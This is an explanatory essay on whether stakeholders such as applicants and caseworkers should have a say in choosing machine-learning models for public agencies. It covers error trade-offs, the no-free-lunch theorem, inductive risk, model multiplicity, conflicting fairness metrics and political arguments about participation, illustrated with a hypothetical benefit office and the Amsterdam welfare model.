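# Involving stakeholders in choosing machine-learning algorithms and models: the arguments, the evidence and the methods

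## What is decided when a model is chosen, and who could have a say

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Tax offices, hospitals and banks use it to choose which returns to audit, which patients to call back and which loans to refuse. A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns the examples into a rule, and a model is the resulting rule, which scores new cases. Several algorithms can usually do the same job, and each can yield many models, so someone has to choose. This step is called model selection, and a data scientist or an engineer nearly always does it.

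A stakeholder is anyone who uses the system, is affected by it or is responsible for it. Most stakeholders have no training in machine learning. People disagree about whether such stakeholders should influence the choice of algorithm and model, and how much. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what options the specialists are choosing between.

### The candidates

Four families cover most of what an organisation is likely to consider.

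Logistic regression gives every recorded fact about a case a weight, adds up the weighted facts and converts the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Anyone can read the weights. A positive weight raises the predicted risk and a negative one lowers it.

A random forest consists of many decision trees, often hundreds, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The algorithm trains each tree on a different random sample of the examples and averages the trees' answers to produce the forest's output. Although a single tree is easy to follow, several hundred at once are not.

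Boosted trees also combine many trees, but the algorithm grows them one after another, each correcting errors the earlier ones left. They often do best on data in rows and columns, and they are about as hard to interpret as a random forest.

Deep learning passes data through many layers of simple arithmetic units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them, which may number in the billions. It dominates work with images, speech and text, but it is not necessarily better on ordinary administrative records. In *Using artificial intelligence to identify administrative errors in unemployment insurance*, Young, Himmelreich and colleagues (2022) compared seven models on 16 years of US audit data. A boosted-tree model beat every deep-learning model on several measures of accuracy.

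Some models are hybrids, such as the explainable boosting machine. It uses boosting to fit a separate curve for each fact (and for some pairs of facts), so a person can see from the income curve, for example, how income changes the predicted risk.

### How the comparison works

Many choices come before anyone trains a candidate model. *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2022) sets out seven steps for a public agency. The first three concern the problem: which decision the agency wants to improve, what data it holds, and how to turn a broad aim into something a computer can count. In the paper's example, an agency wants fewer foster placements to break down. It turns this aim into a monthly risk score for every child in a foster home, which caseworkers use to decide whom to refer first to support services.

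Specialists then train several candidate models and score them on held-out data, which are cases with known outcomes that were left out of training. Scores on the training examples are a poor guide because a model can fit those examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones.

Räz (2025), in *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, compared algorithms for predicting who would draw unemployment benefit in every one of their first twelve months, using Swiss records of more than 160,000 jobseekers a year. Räz trained each model on one year's records and tested it on the next year's, keeping 2019 for the final test. The score was the probability that a model ranks a random person who became long-term unemployed above a random person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A fast variant of boosted trees did best overall, with the explainable boosting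 machine close behind. Logistic regression came last in the earlier years but beat both the random forest and the ordinary boosted trees in 2019, for reasons Räz could not identify. A ranking of algorithms from one year may therefore not hold in the next.

### Two models for a benefit office

Suppose a city office screens 1,000 benefit applications. Of these, 100 need review, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The office is choosing between two models. Either model would flag some applications for staff to investigate, and the rest would go through ordinary processing.

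| | Model A (logistic regression) | Model B (random forest) |
|---|---|---|
| Needed review, missed (false negatives) | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Needed no review, flagged (false positives) | 45 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 85% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 15% |
| Applications flagged in all | 115 | 220 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model gets right. Model A makes 30 + 45 = 75 mistakes, so it is right on 925 applications in 1,000. Model B makes 15 + 135 = 150 mistakes, so it is right on 850. But accuracy counts every mistake as equally bad, and a useless model can score well when few applications need review. A model that flagged nobody would be right on 900 applications, more than Model B, without finding any that need review. The two error rates are more informative. Model B misses half as many of the applications that need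 review but wrongly flags three times as many of those that do not, so the choice between the models depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Neither model is better on both errors. Specialists say that both lie on the Pareto front, the set of models that nobody can improve on one criterion without making them worse on another.

Both models produce scores, and someone sets the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. Lowering Model A's threshold would catch more of the 100 and wrongly flag more of the 900, which might bring its results quite close to Model B's. What looks like a choice of algorithm can therefore partly be a choice of threshold.

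In 2023, Amsterdam piloted a real system of this kind, an explainable boosting machine that flagged welfare applications scoring above 0.56. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a flag allowed investigators to ask for an applicant's bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the home. A flag did not mean that the application was rejected.

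### Fairness, interpretability, cost and privacy

There are many fairness metrics for comparing how a model treats different groups, and they can disagree about which group it treats worse. Lighthouse Reports found that the first version of the Amsterdam model flagged 43.9% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 25.9% of the Dutch applicants who needed none. But among the applicants it flagged, the flag was wrong more often for the Dutch (39.6%) than for the non-Dutch (33.3%). Correcting a gap between groups can also mean that a model finds fewer of the people it is meant to identify. Räz first set a threshold at which a model found 80% of the future long-term unemployed, and the false positive rate rose with age. Räz then used separate thresholds to even out that rate across three age groups. The model's overall accuracy went up, but it found only 66% of the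 future long-term unemployed.

A model is interpretable to the extent that a person can follow how it reaches its output. An assessment catalogue for developers, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), counts logistic regression and single decision trees as interpretable, and expects a written reason from anyone who uses a model that is not. Requiring interpretability does not always reduce accuracy, though many people assume it must. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) explains that a requirement of fairness or interpretability shrinks the set of permitted models, and that the best model in the smaller set cannot beat the best in the larger one but may equal it. Any loss of accuracy has to be measured case by case, and in the Swiss comparison it was small.

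Cost includes computing, and *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) adds the environmental footprint of training. Both are small for models trained on tables of records. The slowest model Räz tried took about twenty minutes to train on four years of data on a desktop computer. Staff time costs the benefit office more than computing, since Model B sends nearly twice as many files to investigators.

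Choosing a model that needs fewer facts about people can reduce the intrusion on their privacy. The data listed in the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch algorithm register include details of applicants' addresses, housing, assets, income and earlier benefits. An explainable boosting machine that Räz cut down to five main facts still scored just under 0.74, in a field where scores between 0.7 and 0.8 are normal.

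### Choosing a ready-made model

An organisation that adopts a ready-made general-purpose model, such as the language models behind chatbots, chooses between finished products. The supplier has already picked the algorithm and done the pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from a very large body of data. Usually the supplier has also done the fine-tuning, a further round of training that shapes the model's behaviour. The buyer can compare products on its own test cases, on price and on where applicants' data will go. It can also write the model's instructions, connect it to its own documents, or fine-tune it further if the supplier allows. It had no part in choosing the supplier's training data, and often it cannot inspect the model.

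Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that each use of such a model needs its own authorisation, because one model can serve many purposes. Approving a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours would not authorise its use for screening benefit claims.

An agency that buys a narrow product can know just as little about it. The Illinois child welfare department hired an outside firm to provide a model that would identify children at risk of death or serious injury. Chor and colleagues report that this proprietary model rated too many children as high-risk and missed some who were later severely harmed, and that its use ended because it performed poorly.

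### What a stakeholder might influence

Talk of having a say in "the model" conflates four decisions. The broadest is whether to build or buy a system at all. The benefit office could, for instance, hire more reviewers instead. This decision is often made before anyone is consulted. In *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), public-sector interviewees said that legislation had already mandated risk-assessment tools, leaving open only how they would be used.

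Choosing a model also involves setting goals and metrics, such as what counts as "needing review", which fairness metric applies and how many missed cases the office will tolerate. Stakeholders might influence the properties that any acceptable model must have, such as providing a reason that a caseworker can give for every flag. The final choice is the algorithm, for example logistic regression or random forest. Bachmann and colleagues consider its technical details usually too specialised for the public to decide directly, but note that people may well have preferences about explainability, bias or environmental impact, all of which depend on the algorithm.

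A decision about one of these can settle another. If a panel of applicants insists that the office flag no more than 5% of blameless people, only Model A meets the demand, so the panel has in effect chosen logistic regression, even if its members have never heard of it. If caseworkers insist on missing no more than 20% of the applications that need review, only Model B meets the demand. If the office accepts both demands, neither model meets them, and the office has to decide again whether to build one.

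### How much influence

How much influence stakeholders have is a separate question from what they influence. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks participation in US urban programmes on eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and most later scales derive from it. Four degrees matter most for model selection.

People who are only informed learn which model the office uses and perhaps why. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement*, a guide for officials, informing gives the public no opportunity to participate. In consultation, the office asks for opinions and considers them but keeps the decision. Arnstein considered consultation on its own a sham because people had no assurance that anyone would heed them. The answers could also mislead. In survey after survey, poor mothers put small playgrounds at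 the top of their wish lists without knowing that free prepaid health insurance was a possible option.

A vote gives each participant a countable share in the result, but its worth depends on whether the result binds the office, how the votes are counted, and who wrote the ballot. Arnstein describes a public meeting in New Haven where officials asked 300 residents for a show of hands on whether they favoured a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) cites critics who call it "pseudo-participation" when people only choose among options that others have fixed. A vote only between Model A and Model B is open to that criticism.

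A veto lets its holder block an option but not impose another. A panel with a veto over models could reject Model B but could not make the office adopt Model A. In Philadelphia, a residents' organisation won the right to review every plan and negotiate any differences before the plan could reach the city council. The law may limit how much decision-making power an organisation can share. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service notes that federal agencies generally may not delegate their authority to decide.

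### Who the stakeholders are, and where they differ

Caseworkers operate the benefit office's system. With Model B, they would receive 220 files, 135 of them false alarms, and would have to explain each flag to the person concerned. Their attitude also affects whether a tool gets used. Räz describes a randomised trial in 21 Swiss employment offices in which a profiling tool had no statistically significant effect on later employment and gained little acceptance among caseworkers.

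Choosing Model B triples the risk of a needless investigation for an applicant with nothing wrong in the file, from 5% to 15%. But an applicant whom the office has underpaid benefits when a model finds the mistake. Young and colleagues found that all their models were relatively poor at spotting underpayments, and that adjusting the best one to catch more of them made it worse at recognising overpayments and error-free claims. Taxpayers who care mainly about money wrongly paid out would resist that adjustment. Managers, who have to answer for the budget, compliance with discrimination law and complaints, may want whichever model is easiest to defend in public.

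Specialists also disagree with one another. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023), machine-learning practitioners chose among three models for detecting toxic posts, and 88% picked the same one based on accuracy figures alone. One practitioner in that majority preferred overpredicting toxicity to underpredicting it, while a dissenter thought it better to miss some toxic posts than to flag a harmless one.

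Positions on stakeholder involvement differ mainly in how many of the four objects they would let stakeholders influence, and how much. One view treats model selection as engineering, which specialists should do to meet goals set by the responsible managers or legislators. A middle position lets stakeholders set the goals and the required properties but leaves the algorithm to specialists. Others would have stakeholders choose from, or veto, a shortlist of models that specialists judge technically acceptable. The most demanding position also gives stakeholders power over whether the system should exist. Supporters of involvement also want it for different reasons. Delgado and colleagues separate the instrumental reason, that participation produces better outcomes, from the normative one, that including the people affected is right in itself. Experiments can test only the instrumental reason.

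## Theoretical arguments that the choice is not purely technical

Philosophers and computer scientists have offered four arguments that testing cannot settle which model is best. If it could, specialists could run the tests and other stakeholders would have little to add. The arguments start from a theorem about learning in general, the fact that some mistakes do more harm than others, the fact that different models can perform equally well in tests, and conflicts between fairness metrics. The argument based on the theorem is the weakest, although the theorem is the most famous of the four starting points.

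The debate uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between epistemic and non-epistemic values. Epistemic values are qualities, above all accuracy, that make a theory or prediction more likely to be true. Non-epistemic values are the other things people care about, such as money, privacy, fair treatment or convenience. A choice is purely technical, as the term is used here, if it can be made on epistemic values alone.

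### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved a group of results called the no-free-lunch theorems. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no facts about its temperature, colour and smell. There are 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide the kinds into tasty and not tasty. Each of the 256 is a possible target function, meaning the true rule that a learning algorithm is meant to find.

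Suppose an algorithm is given the right answers for six of the eight kinds and must predict the other two. Four target functions fit those six answers. Whatever the algorithm predicts, both predictions are right under one of the four functions, one is right under two of them, and neither is right under the last. Averaged over the four functions, every algorithm's error on the two unseen kinds is therefore 1/2.

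Wolpert's theorem generalises this. Let A be any learning algorithm, S a set of training examples that leaves some cases unseen, and A(S) the model that A produces from S. For yes-or-no predictions in which every mistake counts the same,

average, over all target functions, of the error of A(S) on cases outside S = 1/2.

The right-hand side does not depend on A. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) applies this result to model selection. Two scientists test the same list of favourite algorithms on held-out data. One adopts the algorithm that did best, which is standard cross-validation, and the other adopts the one that did worst. Averaged over all target functions, the two scientists do equally well.

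The philosophy paper *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning* (Dotan, 2020, *Synthese*) uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that choosing a theory requires non-epistemic values. A learning algorithm is a procedure for choosing the hypothesis that best fits some data, so a theorem about all algorithms covers all ways of choosing hypotheses. If we assume nothing about the problem, Dotan argues, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another. Simplicity and the other epistemic virtues do not help, because we would have to justify them without appealing to accuracy. Non-epistemic values are then the natural candidates for choosing between hypotheses.

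Dotan sees an advantage in arguing from mathematics, because most examples of values in science come from politically loaded fields and a critic can dismiss them as lapses by imperfect scientists. In a conference summary, *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, Dotan says that the theorem applies to every field, and that values remain essential even when we restrict the range of possible datasets, as people do in practice. If that is right, nobody could prefer logistic regression to a random forest on technical grounds alone.

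### Why the theorem proves less than it seems to

Critics have concentrated on the uniform average, which treats every possible pattern of answers as equally likely. Under that assumption, the cases we have seen carry no information about the ones we haven't, so even after a million examples the best guess about the next case is still fifty-fifty. All algorithms perform equally well on average because there is nothing to learn. A benefit office that accepted this assumption would have no reason to build a model.

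Wolpert calls the uniform distribution a tool for proving things about other distributions and does not recommend it as an assumption. But he argues that anyone who thinks one algorithm is better should give a formal reason to believe that real problems suit it. In his view, pointing out that the world is not uniformly random is not such a reason. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has the burden of proof backwards. They see no clear meaning in a probability distribution over all possible learning problems, so they see no need to defend one.

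A weaker result holds without the uniform average. Every algorithm that works from data alone does badly on some problem that another algorithm does well on. Every such algorithm therefore relies on an assumption, called its inductive bias, about which patterns to expect.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take this assumption as an input. The user supplies data and a class of candidate rules, such as all decision trees of a certain size, and the algorithm picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. If the class contains N rules and there are n random examples, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most √(ln N / (2n)). By the same mathematics, an algorithm that picked the rule with the most mistakes would come close to the worst rule in the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this a model-relative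 justification, where "model" means the class of candidate rules, not the trained product. It gives a good reason to prefer cross-validation to choosing the algorithm with the worst cross-validation score, whatever list of algorithms someone starts with, but no reason to start with one list over another.

Knowledge of the subject can supply that reason. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* describes a neural network that LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from US mail. To make it accurate, they designed it around what they knew about shapes, for instance that a detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in others. An assumption of this kind is neither a general virtue like simplicity nor a social value, so Dotan's argument appears to leave out an option. The assumption may have no ultimate justification, but non-epistemic values would not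 provide one either, since a wish to treat applicants kindly, for example, is not evidence about which applications need review.

Sterkenburg accepts that practical considerations also shaped the network. The team used a measure of error that suited their training method, and made other choices that accuracy did not determine. He leaves open whether such practical considerations should be grouped with ethical and social values. They probably should not be when deciding who should have a say, since few benefit applicants will have a view on how a network's initial weights are set.

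In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) question the theorem's relevance because real datasets are unlike most of those in Wolpert's average. The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Nearly all the datasets in Wolpert's average are incompressible, since at most one in 512 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real datasets compress well, and datasets from very different fields seem to share the structure that makes this possible. In one experiment, the researchers turned each row of ordinary data tables, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into a small picture and trained networks designed for images on the results. The networks predicted well even though the pictures had no visual structure.

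This shows that a general-purpose algorithm can do well on many real problems, but the office still has to test the good candidates to find out which will do best on benefit applications.

### How much testing can settle

Suppose an office has M candidate models and n past cases with known outcomes, none of them used in training. For a single model, the probability that its error rate on those cases differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. For M models, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most M times as large. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

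ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

If M = 100 million models, n = 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, then 2M/δ is 4 billion, its natural logarithm is about 22.1, and ε = √(22.1 / 20,000) ≈ 0.033. With 95% confidence, all 100 million measured error rates are within 3.3 percentage points of the true ones. Goldblum and colleagues make nearly the same calculation at 99% confidence. They report a gap of 3.4 points for 20,000 cases, but their formula gives 2.4 points for 20,000 cases and 3.4 for 10,000.

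The number of models has little effect on ε because it appears inside a logarithm. With two models, ε falls to about 1.5 points. Models A and B from the benefit office differ by 7.5 points in accuracy, so if that difference is real, 10,000 past cases are enough to show which is more accurate. Estimates of their false negative rates are less precise because only about 1,000 of the 10,000 applications would need review. For those rates ε is 4.7 points, which is still small enough to distinguish 30% from 15%.

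The guarantee holds only if the past cases are a random sample of the kind of cases the model will be used on, and their outcomes were recorded correctly. Both conditions can fail. The ranking of algorithms in Räz's Swiss data changed in 2019, and an office that learns the true outcome only for the files it investigates does not have a random sample. Fixing these problems requires better data or a caseworker who knows how the records were produced, not a value judgement.

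So the no-free-lunch argument doesn't justify bringing values into comparisons of accuracy. Testing can usually find a good model, but only after someone has decided what counts as a mistake and how much each kind matters.

### Mistakes with unequal costs

In philosophy, inductive risk is the risk that a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence turns out to be wrong. The argument from inductive risk goes back to a 1953 paper by Richard Rudner. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to judge whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson applies this to machine learning with an example that Sterkenburg retells. A program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes can be fairly inaccurate if it switches on an office light, but it needs to be much better if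 it keeps a self-driving car from hitting people.

Suppose that, for the benefit office, missing an application that needs review is r times as bad as flagging one that does not. Model A misses 30 and wrongly flags 45, so its weighted error total is 30r + 45. Model B's is 15r + 135. B is better when r is greater than 6, that is, when missing one application is worse than wrongly flagging six.

| Value of r | Cost of Model A | Cost of Model B | Better model |
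|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 150 | A |
| 3 | 135 | 180 | A |
| 6 | 225 | 225 | equal |
| 10 | 345 | 285 | B |

More test cases would make the four counts more precise, but they would not determine r. The value of r depends on how an investigation affects an honest applicant, what the office could have done with the money it lost, and how one weighs the two. Choosing by accuracy still assumes a value for r. It sets r to 1, which hardly anyone would defend for cancer screening, where a miss can delay treatment of a deadly disease and a false alarm usually means more tests.

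Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that the costs of errors matter before there is a finished model to accept or reject. A bank can turn away a loan applicant who would have repaid, or lend to one who will not. A cautious bank minds the second mistake more, and a bank that likes risk minds the first. In cost-sensitive learning, modellers write the ratio of these costs into the quantity that training minimises, so two banks with the same records and the same algorithm can end up with different models. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues more broadly that building a system to predict whether offenders will reoffend requires many trade-offs that reflect values, at stages from framing the problem to deciding how much to disclose about the finished system.

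The classic objection comes from Richard Jeffrey's 1956 reply to Rudner. Jeffrey thought scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave whoever has to act to judge how serious each possible mistake would be. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child and a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey need the same probability, but the consequences of a mistake differ, so no single verdict on the vaccine suits both.

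Jeffrey's proposal fits machine learning rather well. Specialists could deliver a model that gives each application a probability p of needing review, and the office could choose the threshold. Flagging an application produces a false alarm with probability 1 − p, and leaving it alone produces a miss, which is r times as bad, with probability p. Flagging is therefore the better choice when p is greater than 1/(1 + r). This threshold is 50% when r = 1 and about 14% when r = 6.

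This moves the value judgement from the specialist to someone else, though it may not move all of it. As Karaca recounts, later philosophers answered Jeffrey that assigning a probability already involves choices about data and methods, any of which can go wrong with consequences for people. Model selection adds a difficulty of its own, because one model may be better at separating cases near a 14% threshold and another near 50%. In that case, r determines which model to adopt as well as where to set the threshold.

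The argument has limits. If a third model missed only 15 applications and wrongly flagged only 45, it would be at least as good as A and B on both counts, and the office could adopt it without discussing r. Even choosing between A and B does not require an exact value of r. A manager who is sure that a miss is two to four times as bad as a false alarm can choose A. The value judgement becomes unavoidable only when each candidate makes fewer of one kind of mistake but more of the other, and reasonable values of r fall on both sides of the break-even point.

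Johnson's second argument, which is meant to apply more widely, is that no one can draw a clean line between epistemic and non-epistemic values. For example, regulators approved a sleeping drug after trials that ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism, and women took doses that were too high. Treating the male body as the standard case looked like a preference for simplicity, but it rested on a social assumption. Sterkenburg thinks this argument is too hasty. Theorists who prove a guarantee for a learning rule are trying to find out what leads to accurate predictions, and that aim does not become social just because they live in a society. The drug example shows that a choice which looks technical can hide a judgement about whose errors matter, but not that every technical choice does.

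Philosophers also disagree about whether inductive risk determines how to balance accuracy and interpretability. Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that inductive risk imposes higher standards on the external validation of models. Buchholz disputes the common view that only non-epistemic values can resolve the trade-off.

### Ties between models

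Specialists could train a Model C on the same records as Model A and find that it also misses 30 of the 100 applications and wrongly flags 45 of the 900. The two models would have the same accuracy, error rates and total cost at every value of r, but they could make different mistakes. If 25 of the wrongly flagged applicants are the same people under both, then 20 others face a needless investigation only under A, and another 20 only under C. The models may also differ in how many personal facts they use, or in whether a caseworker can follow them.

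Model multiplicity is the existence of many models that are nearly equal in accuracy but differ in other ways. The set of these models is called the Rashomon set. Karaca explains that such sets exist because a finite body of data is compatible with many models, and that the modeller's choice of method determines which one results. Black, Raghavan and Barocas argue in *Model Multiplicity* (2022) that developers can therefore pursue other aims, such as fairness or interpretability, without giving up accuracy. They add that a person who gets a bad result can ask why the organisation did not use an equally accurate model that would have treated them better. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) that for noisy tabular data, the kind a benefit office holds, the set will often include a simple model. Räz's 2025 results are consistent with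 this, since the explainable boosting machine, which is readable, performed nearly as well as the best model.

In principle, many of these ties would disappear with enough test data. But the bound given earlier requires nearly nine million cases to guarantee the right ranking of two models whose true accuracies differ by a tenth of a percentage point. A test that compares the models case by case would need fewer, though an office with a few thousand past files will often still be unable to rank its best candidates. A difference of a tenth of a point also may not matter much to anyone.

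Multiplicity matters when the tied models differ in something people care about, because the usual excuse for ignoring that difference, that accuracy would suffer, no longer applies. In other cases, breaking the tie may not need to involve values. A specialist could toss a coin, take the model that is cheapest to run, or average the outputs of several models. If A and C differ only in which 20 blameless people they flag, and neither group has a better claim to be left alone, a coin toss is arguably as fair as anything else.

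### Fairness metrics that cannot all hold

The best-known dispute about fairness metrics concerns COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending in the United States. As Sterkenburg summarises it, critics objected that its false positive and false negative rates differed between groups. Others then showed that its scores were equally reliable across groups, meaning that among people with the same score, roughly the same proportion of each group reoffended. Later work proved that no system can satisfy both criteria except in trivial cases.

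The proof for a model that simply flags people is short, and the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a version of it in 2017. In some group, let p be the share of people who need review, c the share of those whom the model catches, w the share of the others whom it wrongly flags, and q the share of its flags that are right. Correct flags make up pc of the group and wrong flags (1 − p)w, so q = pc / (pc + (1 − p)w). Rearranging gives

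w/c = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − q) / q].

If two groups have the same error rates, the left side is the same for both. If flags are also equally reliable for both groups, the last factor is the same too, so p must be the same. When the groups differ in p, the model therefore can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags, unless it makes no false alarms or catches nobody.

Suppose the 1,000 benefit applicants form two groups of 500. In group X, 80 applications need review, and in group Y, 20 do. The two versions of Model A below catch 70% of the applications that need review in each group.

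| | Equal error rates: X | Equal error rates: Y | Equally reliable flags: X | Equally reliable flags: Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 21 of 420 (5%) | 24 of 480 (5%) | 36 of 420 (8.6%) | 9 of 480 (1.9%) |
| Flags that are wrong | 21 of 77 (27%) | 24 of 38 (63%) | 36 of 92 (39%) | 9 of 23 (39%) |

Both versions make 75 mistakes in total, so neither accuracy nor any value of r can settle the choice between them. Equal error rates are better for a blameless applicant in group X, while equally reliable flags are better for one in group Y. A caseworker might also prefer equally reliable flags, because a flag would then mean the same thing for applicants in either group. The Amsterdam welfare model showed the same conflict between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

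The conflict is more serious when the groups' shares are further apart. If 55 people in X and 45 in Y needed review, equally reliable flags would leave false positive rates of about 5.6% and 4.5%, which many people could accept. And if investigators looked harder at group X in the past, part of the gap between 80 and 20 may reflect that scrutiny rather than a real difference between the groups.

Dropping the model does not remove the trade-offs. In *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp studied a matched sample of 67,784 Black and White people under federal supervision, and argue that these trade-offs are part of the task whether an algorithm or a human makes the prediction. The formula supports their argument, since it would also hold if caseworkers did the flagging by hand. One metric may be the right one and the other irrelevant,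 but that is a claim about fairness, which no test on held-out data can confirm.

### From a value judgement to a stakeholder's judgement

Choosing a model requires a value judgement when one candidate makes fewer mistakes of one kind but more of another, when models that perform equally well differ in ways that matter to people, or when fairness metrics conflict. A data scientist who accepts the software's default settings also makes a value judgement, perhaps without noticing.

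Even if the choice involves values, it does not follow that stakeholders should make it. A city council could set the cost ratio by law, and a manager could choose the fairness metric and be accountable for it. Philosophers who agree that values are involved assign the judgement to different people. Rudner thought that scientists make it as part of their work. Jeffrey, as Karaca reads him, left it to those who use the results or feel their effects. Karaca refers to the values of a model's intended users, who in the benefit office would be the staff, not the applicants.

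The arguments apply mainly to decisions about how serious different mistakes are, which fairness metric to use and what properties a model should have. Once someone has made these decisions, specialists can often choose between logistic regression and a random forest by testing, much as they do now. Whether the people affected should make these decisions depends on further premises about who is entitled and competent to do so.

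## Political and ethical arguments for and against a stakeholder say

Most of the arguments for letting applicants, caseworkers and other stakeholders make some of these value judgements come from political philosophy, and they differ in how much influence they justify.

### Why stakeholders might have a claim

If the office chooses Model B over Model A, 90 more applicants in every 1,000 will be investigated although nothing is wrong with their applications. It seems natural that they should have some say, simply because the choice affects them. Political theorists call the general idea the all-affected interests principle: everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to take part in making it.

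Taken literally, the principle includes far too many people. Taxpayers lose money when the office misses an overpayment, and landlords lose rent when it delays a payment. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) also counts people with only an indirect connection to a system, such as those whose online posts end up as training data. A narrower principle would include only the people over whom the office exercises power, here the applicants. Both principles identify who should have a say but not what form it should take. Applicants who vote in city elections, for example, already have a say of a kind.

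Stakeholders also know things that developers don't. A caseworker might know that people on irregular shifts often send their payslips late, so a late payslip usually means nothing, even though a model could learn to treat it as a warning sign. Ajmani and colleagues cite a study of child welfare algorithms in which including parents in the design gave a fuller picture of how the algorithms might fall short. According to Data & Society's *Democratizing AI*, evidence from several fields indicates that well-run public participation helps to avert harm, either because the project improves or because the community's opposition stops it.

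This is a good reason to ask people, but it gives them no right to decide. If the office could learn the same facts from its complaint records, this argument would give it no reason to hold a meeting. The argument also depends on asking the right people. Delgado and colleagues describe a project on AI for education that asked educators to think like children instead of asking the children, so the answers showed what educators believe about children.

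Some philosophers argue that having a say matters even when it doesn't improve the outcome. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) draw on research into courts and other authorities, which found that people are more satisfied with a result, favourable or not, when they think the procedure was fair. People care about "voice", the opportunity to be heard, and about whether the decision-maker is visibly willing to consider their needs. In a 2019 experiment they discuss, explaining how an algorithm divided goods among participants did not make the division seem fairer to them. It did seem fairer when they could discuss and change it, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that the participants may just have discovered that the algorithm's division was hard to improve on.

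A procedure can also seem fair when it isn't, since a skilful office could make applicants feel heard and then ignore them. Not everyone agrees that procedure matters in itself. Wielinga and Buijsman cite the philosopher Sune Holm, who holds that accuracy and fairness fully account for the legitimacy of an algorithm used in medical referral decisions. On that view, stakeholders should have a say only if it leads to better models.

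Wielinga and Buijsman's other argument relies less on how people feel and more on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of domination. People dominate others when they can determine the conditions under which the others act and the others have no such power over them. Wielinga and Buijsman report that civil servants in Dutch municipalities have often introduced algorithms on their own authority, without a policy decision by the government. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, compare the people subject to such systems to the subjects of a benevolent dictator, who live well but have no guarantee that it will last. Similarly, if applicants have a say only because the current manager likes to consult them, a later manager can take it away.

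If the worry is domination, applicants would need more than consultation. They would need a power that the office cannot withdraw at will, such as a veto over the shortlist or a right to challenge the model after the office has chosen it. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) favour the right to challenge, arguing that giving the public ways to contest decisions collectively is an important protection against decisions that are mistaken, exclusionary or arbitrary.

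### Whether elected bodies already provide the control

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich is the best-known critic of these arguments. His paper *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) opposes the call for more people to take a direct part in more decisions about AI. He argues that AI does not need the kind of legitimation that participation would provide, and that participation duplicates existing forms of government and uses resources in a way that leads to injustice. He also considers it morally short-sighted and the wrong response to the injustices that prompted the call.

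In Maas and Moreno Inglés's account of the first reason, participation takes resources, which could be justified if something coerces people, pervasively affects their lives or involves them in a system of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI does none of these things by itself. It coerces people only in places such as courts and government offices, which already coerced them without it. The benefit office, for example, could demand bank statements before it had a model. An elected legislature passed the law that allows this, so a panel of applicants would duplicate existing control.

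Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people in a broader sense, because medicine, finance and the courts now depend on it and nobody can opt out. This sense of coercion is too broad, since people cannot opt out of accounting standards either, and few would want a citizens' panel on each of them.

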